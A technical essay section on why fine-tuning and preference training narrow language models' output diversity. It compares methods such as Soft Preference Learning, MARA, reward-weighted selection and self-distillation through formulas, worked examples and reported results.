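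If fine-tuning copies the spread of its data, more training on narrow data should make a model's responses less varied. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that the models they trained wrote less varied responses when they saw more fine-tuning examples or fitted them better. They also compared released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes by labeling features of their stories, such as genre and location. Stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among aligned models. Temperature scaling could explain this only if larger models were sharpened more. Springer and colleagues suggest instead that larger models fit the narrow data more closely.

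*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, damaged calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. An online post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that some RLHF models had higher entropy than their base models. It also reports that the more collapsed model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

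Fine-tuning can also leave a model too diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the chance that two independent responses to a prompt coincide:

C(π) = Σ π(y)²

They divide the model's value by the target population's. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than the target's. If people split evenly between two answers but a model chooses evenly among four, the values are 0.5 for people and 0.25 for the model, so the ratio is 0.5. With too little training data, a model can keep some probability on answers that people don't give.

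Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three public opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On human solutions to programming problems, where the researchers scored similarity instead of exact matches, the models' starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, on both sides of the target of 1. With enough examples, the median ratios moved toward 1.

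They also prove that the gap between the model's C and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from target to model. This bound is useful for survey answers, where a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gap of at most 0.1. For long responses it is often uninformative, because the total divergence can easily exceed 1 nat and C never exceeds 1.

This result is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that more data reduces diversity. In both cases the model moves toward its training data, and assistant responses are usually less varied than survey respondents' answers. The two papers also use different baselines, since "over-diverse" here means more varied than people, not than the base model.

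Fine-tuning doesn't have to collapse a model's output distribution, and it can broaden the distribution considerably when the training data is designed to be random. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw numbers from specified probability distributions. When asked for things like a random city or animal, the fine-tuned models spread their first token over 10 to 100 times as many options as before. The training sometimes made the models worse at arithmetic.

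### What a released pair cannot identify

Even if one temperature fit the difference between the models perfectly, the fit would not show what caused the difference. We can estimate γ by comparing the two models, but γ depends only on the ratio a/β, so a weak preference for likely text with a small β can give the same γ as a stronger preference with a larger β. Supervised fine-tuning on data that favors likely responses could also produce the same exponent without any reward.

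A poor fit is just as ambiguous, because the reward might favor something other than likely text, or training might have stopped far from its optimum. Released models usually differ in reward, β, data and optimizer all at once. Olmo 3 is unusually open, but its Instruct and Think training routes differ in fine-tuning data, preference pairs and starting point, so Karouzos and colleagues can conclude only that the timing of the loss varies with the data.

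A more informative comparison than any of those above would use the checkpoints immediately before and after preference training, along with the reward model and β. For a given prompt, regressing the change in each response's total log-probability on its earlier log-probability would estimate γ − 1. Researchers could then compare this estimate with the a/β obtained from the reward scores by the regression proposed earlier. A mismatch would suggest that the discrepancy came from the training process rather than the reward.

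## Methods that change the sharpening and the reward separately

Changing one part of the training objective and measuring the effect tests what causes a loss of diversity more directly than comparing released models does. In the formula for the optimum, the methods below change the exponent on the reference model, the reward, or both.

### A separate weight on entropy

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives the entropy bonus its own weight, η (α in their notation):

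J(π) = E[r(x, y)] + η · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y | x)]

Collecting the terms into a divergence, as in the derivation of π*, gives

J(π) = η log Z(x) − η · KL(π ‖ π_η)

π_η(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(β/η) · exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

So π_η is the new optimum. The ordinary optimum π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and raising that to the power β/η gives exactly π_η. The new optimum is therefore the ordinary RLHF or DPO optimum at a sequence-level temperature of T = η/β. Sampling from a model at such a temperature is impractical, but here training builds the temperature into the model, which can then generate text in the usual way. The version without a reward model changes the DPO formula in one place:

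P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(η log [π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x)] − β log [π_ref(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

With η = 1, the raters' odds enter the optimum without amplification. At the usual β of 0.1, η = 1 requires T = 10. T = 2 still amplifies the odds a lot. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, at the optimum. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with settings between ordinary DPO and η = 1, and suggest that noise in the preference data makes some amplification useful.

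The extra entropy weight can cancel a typicality bias, but it also weakens the effect of the rest of the reward. If the reward is a · log π_ref + u, the exponent on π_ref becomes (β + a)/η and the tilt becomes exp(u/η). With β = 0.1 and a = 0.05, ordinary training gives an exponent of 1.5. Setting η to 0.15 returns the exponent to 1, but a gap of 0.3 in u then multiplies the odds by about 7 instead of 20. A gain in diversity could therefore come from cancelling the typicality bias or from weakening the effect of u.

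*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same family of distributions by maximizing entropy subject to a minimum reward and a maximum KL divergence. If λ is the multiplier on the KL limit, the exponent on the reference model is λ/(λ + 1). When the reward's multiplier is λ/β, the solution is the RLHF optimum at T = 1 + 1/λ, so its entropy is at least as high as at T = 1.

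However, the paper sets the two limits at the reward and divergence of the RLHF solution. If that solution is the exact optimum, no other distribution can satisfy both limits, because any other distribution scores lower on reward minus β times divergence. Increasing diversity then requires lower reward or higher divergence. Diversity can increase without either change only if the original model fell short of its optimum.

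### Tests on Mistral-7B

Slocum and colleagues used Soft Preference Learning to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences, with β = 0.1 and T between 1 and 11. They compared it with an ordinary DPO model sampled at token-level temperatures up to 1.5, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. It was still better in six of the nine when the DPO model could also use sampling rules that drop unlikely tokens.

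The DPO model produced non-words at a token-level temperature of 1.4, while the Soft Preference Learning models stayed mostly readable even at T = 11. Sequence-level temperature alone doesn't explain this difference. If every step of the DPO optimum were like the earlier example, with 99.9% of the probability on one good token and the rest spread over 1,000 bad ones, the two kinds of temperature would be identical, and half of all tokens would be bad at T = 2. A more likely explanation is that training stopped well short of the optimum. The loss compares pairs of readable responses from a dataset, so it doesn't directly make gibberish more likely.

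For math problems, Slocum and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of the Mistral-7B base model and counted how many problems each trained model solved within 128 attempts:

| Problems | DPO | DPO, token-level T = 1.1 | DPO, token-level T = 1.2 | Soft Preference Learning, T = 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8% | 98.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
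| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 63.9% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 21.7% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, easy | 92.8% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 86.1% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 46.9% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 21.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard GSM8K and hard MATH sets, though at different temperatures, and ordinary DPO did best on both medium sets. When both methods also used min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K set, while Soft Preference Learning still did best on the hard MATH set.

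On hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning at T = 1.1 was right on 1.24% of single attempts, compared with 1.43% for DPO, yet it solved more problems in 128 attempts. This can happen if its successes are spread more evenly over the problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 2% of the time and another never. With 128 attempts at each, it solves 46% of the problems on average. If it solved each 0.8% of the time, its average success rate per attempt would fall from 1% to 0.8%, but it would solve 64% of the problems. For a given average rate, greater variance across problems lowers the expected share solved, because the chance of at least one success is a concave function of the single-attempt rate. Slocum and colleagues therefore have the direction wrong when they credit the gain to greater variance in success rates.

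They also measured calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made the fine-tuned model more overconfident, and raising T during training reduced the calibration error to below the fine-tuned model's. That agrees with the formula. But for one-letter answers the two kinds of temperature are the same, so raising the DPO model's sampling temperature should work just as well. T also can't change which letter is most likely at the exact optimum, so the slightly higher accuracy they report for T just above 1 must come from some other difference between the training runs.

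All the runs used a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, so they can't separate the benefit of a weaker reward from the benefit of a flatter reference model. A useful comparison would be to raise the ordinary KL coefficient to 0.2, which would weaken the reward by the same amount as T = 2 while leaving the exponent on π_ref at 1. Slocum and colleagues chose 0.1 for the math runs because it worked substantially better than the 0.01 in the recipe they were following, which hints that reward strength matters by itself.

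### Flattening the target above a threshold

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold τ for a good response and an "anchor" z, which is the good response that the reference model finds most likely. The new reward is

r̄(y) = r(y), if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)], if r(y) ≥ τ

For any response above the threshold, the weight in the optimum is then

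π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

The right side does not depend on y, so all good responses are equally likely. Above the threshold, the reward has a typicality weight of −β, which makes the sharpening exponent zero. Below it, the ordinary tilt applies. In the earlier example with four answers, the two correct ones had reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and ended up with 75% and 25%. With β = 0.1, MARA raises the reward of the rarer one from 1 to 1.11, and the target gives each 50%.

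MARA also replaces every good response's reward with the anchor's. This removes both causes of a narrow target, the reference model's imbalance and the differences in reward. However, the target no longer favors an excellent response over one that just passes the threshold.

A flat distribution over strings may not be flat over ideas, because an idea with more acceptable wordings gets more probability. The same effect favors long responses. If there are e⁵⁰ acceptable short responses and e¹⁰⁰ acceptable long ones, the target almost never produces a short one. In practice, training is unlikely to reach this target, because the algorithm picks its anchor from each batch of samples and gives no bonus to a good response that the model never generates.

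In the earlier experiment on picking 1 or 2 at random, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often instead of collapsing to a single number, and they still learned the required format.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model. The table gives results on a separate set of creative prompts, with ten responses per prompt. RLOO is a standard alternative to GRPO, and MARA here modifies the rewards in an RLOO-style algorithm.

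| Model | Reward from a second reward model | Functionally distinct responses | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors on the number of distinct responses are about 0.25, so the difference between RLOO and MARA with the usual penalty could easily be chance. The forward-penalty version did clearly better, but the table has no ordinary run with that penalty, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from MARA. Ordinary training had also barely reduced the number of distinct responses, so by that measure there was little lost diversity to restore.

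The third test was in chemistry, where language models write molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, similarity to known drugs and ease of synthesis. Limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, the standard algorithm, REINVENT, found 6,569 distinct high-scoring molecules in one task and 5,433 in another. Adding MARA raised these counts to 6,834 and 5,635. A measure of broader structural variety fell from 67 to 59 in the first task and rose from 35 to 36 in the second, so the additional molecules did not clearly include more kinds of molecule. When GX-Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on the reward, however, REINVENT alone found more molecules than REINVENT with MARA in three of four comparisons.

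### Choosing the exponent from data

Wang and colleagues fit both parts of the tempered and tilted distribution, the exponent on the reference model and the weight on the reward, to a small set of questions with known answers. Their aim is to limit the damage from a flawed reward. The method needs no training of the language model. It draws candidates from the reference model, scores each one, and picks among them with probabilities proportional to

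exp((γ − 1) · log π_ref(y | x) + w · r(x, y))

where w plays the role of 1/β. The exponent is γ − 1 because the candidates already come from π_ref once.

The cleanest test used multiple-choice science questions with images, which have so few possible answers that the researchers could calculate the distribution exactly. They paired the LLaVA-1.5-7B model with artificial rewards of varying accuracy and fitted γ and w on 200 questions. When the reward was highly accurate, the fitted γ was close to zero, so the reference model's preferences had little effect. At moderate accuracy, γ was larger. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, w turned negative because such a reward tended to favor wrong answers.

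The best exponent was often far from 1, its value in ordinary KL-regularized training. But the fit maximized accuracy and didn't reward diversity. Wang and colleagues also show that accuracy sometimes keeps improving as the weights grow without limit, in which case the size of the fitted weights depends on when the fitting stops. These exponents are evidence about which distribution gives the most accurate answers, not about how much sharpening RLHF causes.

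A second experiment, on grade-school math, combined the likelihood scores of four language models. When a model generated the candidates, the fitted weight on its own score was −0.04 for Gemma-3-1B, −2.4 for Qwen2-1.5B, 17.0 for Qwen3-0.6B and 8.8 for Phi-3.5-mini. These weights apply to average log-likelihood per token. For a response of L tokens, a weight of ω corresponds to an exponent of 1 + (ω − 1)/L on the probability of the whole response. At 200 tokens, the four exponents are about 0.995, 0.98, 1.08 and 1.04, all close to 1 despite the wide range of weights.

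Even these figures understate the preference for likely text, because the other three models' scores are part of the same sum and different models tend to assign high probability to the same text. When Gemma generated the candidates, the four weights added up to about 47, which would correspond to an exponent of 1.23 if all four models gave identical scores. The fitted combination raised Gemma's accuracy from 44% to 60% and Phi's from 82% to 84%.

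### Self-distillation

Some training methods have a narrower optimum even when every correct answer is equally good. In on-policy self-distillation, a model answers a question several times, and a copy of the model, the teacher, sees one of the correct answers. Training then moves the model's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum for a fixed teacher and an added KL penalty of weight β:

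π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(E[i(y; d)]/(1 + β))

i(y; d) = log [π_ref(y | x, d)/π_ref(y | x)]

Here d is the correct answer that the teacher sees, and i(y; d) is how much seeing d raises the log-probability of y. This is an ordinary exponential tilt with i as the reward and 1 + β as the KL coefficient. Two correct responses get different rewards if one resembles the sampled answers more than the other.

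Suppose 75% of a model's correct solutions use algebra and 25% use geometry. If showing the teacher a solution of either kind multiplies its odds for that kind by 4, the log-odds of algebra rise by an average of (0.75 − 0.25) · log 4 = log 2. With β = 0, this doubles the odds of algebra over geometry from 3:1 to 6:1. If the teacher is then updated to match the student, as happens gradually in practice, a second round raises the odds to about 16:1. Ordinary KL-regularized training with a 0/1 reward would leave the odds at 3:1.

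On four sets of science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the pattern that one would expect from a narrower distribution. The figures are average percentages of questions solved:

| Model and method | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

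The self-distilled models nevertheless had higher entropy per token than the GRPO models, another case where entropy is a poor measure of useful variety.

In the algebra example, showing the teacher equal numbers of algebra and geometry solutions would stop the odds from rising. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried something similar on a task where the model had to find paths through a graph. They took correct answers from models trained for diversity, but the self-distilled models still used few kinds of path, so the bias toward common answers can't be the only cause of the low diversity. The formula suggests another possible cause. At β = 0 the optimum is a normalized geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. A geometric mean is small if any one of its factors is tiny, so a response that is likely after one demonstration but extremely unlikely after the others gets little probability,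 however varied the demonstrations are.

### Remedies and causes

Changing a term can restore diversity even if that term didn't cause the narrowing. For example, a larger entropy bonus spreads out the target whether the narrowing came from typicality bias, unequal rewards or narrow fine-tuning data.

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) is an example of the mistake. Its method also gives entropy a larger weight than the preference for likely text, which adds a term to the optimum that favors rare responses. The paper describes this as counteracting a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in standard RLHF, but its own equations show that the boost to each response in the standard optimum depends only on the reward, so there is no opposite term to cancel. The added term is useful if you want more diversity than the reference model has.

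The same problem affects the 1-or-2 experiment. The runs that gave only one number had missed their target distribution, although GX-Chen and colleagues call collapse "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution" on their project page. MARA therefore fixed the collapse by changing a target that hadn't caused it. This may have worked because a balanced mixture is easier to maintain during training than a lopsided one. The drift toward the more common of two equally rewarded answers vanishes when they are equally common.

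The size of the correction would be more informative than its success. Suppose we subtract c · log π_ref from the reward and look for the c that brings equally good responses back to their odds under the base model. If a typicality weight a caused all the narrowing, the answer is c = a at every β. If supervised fine-tuning had also sharpened the base model by an exponent s, the answer would be

c = a + β(1 − 1/s)

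The right correction grows with β. With a = 0.05 and s = 2, for instance, it is 0.10 at β = 0.1 and 0.15 at β = 0.2. Plotting the correction c against β would separate the two causes, and a correction that varied erratically between random seeds would suggest imperfect optimization. MARA can't be used for this test because it always sets the correction to β, and Slocum and colleagues varied the entropy weight at only one β.

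### Tilting a fixed pool of responses

Researchers can also study the target without training a model at all. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They scored every response with a reward model and gave response i the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ exp(rⱼ/β)

The weights don't include the reference probabilities because the responses already occur in the pool in proportion to them. The weighted pool approximates the optimum π*, and its average reward and KL divergence, which is log 8,192 + Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, are easy to calculate. Aouad and colleagues used this to study how the achievable reward grows with the amount of preference data. They did not measure diversity or try a temperature change.

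Weighting the same pool in proportion to π_ref(yᵢ | x)^(γ − 1) would also turn it into a sample at temperature 1/γ. The regression proposed earlier would supply the γ that the formula predicts for each prompt. One could then check whether the tilted and temperature-scaled pools give the most weight to the same ideas, and how much variety each has lost. If a model trained on the same reward at the same β produced much less varied responses than the tilted pool, the extra loss would have to come from training.

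The pool is too small for strong tilts, however. It can't represent a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and the approximation fails well before that. If rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation 1, a β of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 150 equally weighted responses, but a β of 0.33 leaves about one. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.1 is far too low for this pool. Temperature changes have a similar limit. If log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 nats, γ can go up to about 1.1. That covers the exponent of 1.03 estimated earlier for 200-token responses, but not the full reward tilt that would accompany it at β = 0.1.
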